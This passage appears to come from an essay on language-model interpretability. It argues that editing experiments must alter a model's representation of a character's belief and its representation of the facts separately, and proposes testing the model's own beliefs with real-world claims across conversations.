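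Compositional structure helps to separate what a model represents as true from what it represents someone else as believing. If the model accepts that Carla believes the cup contains coffee, "the cup contains coffee" is only part of the proposition it accepts, and marking the whole proposition as true should not mark that part as true. Prakash and colleagues' edits changed a model's answer about what Carla believes, but showing that the two representations are separate requires editing each of them. Changing the model's representation of Carla's belief should alter its prediction of what she will say is in the cup, but not its advice to someone who can't drink tea. Changing its representation of the cup's contents should alter the advice but not the prediction.

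In a story, even this would show only what the model accepts as part of the story. A test of the model's own beliefs would have to use claims about the real world, such as that Lisbon is in Portugal, and check whether the model relies on them across different conversations and roles.
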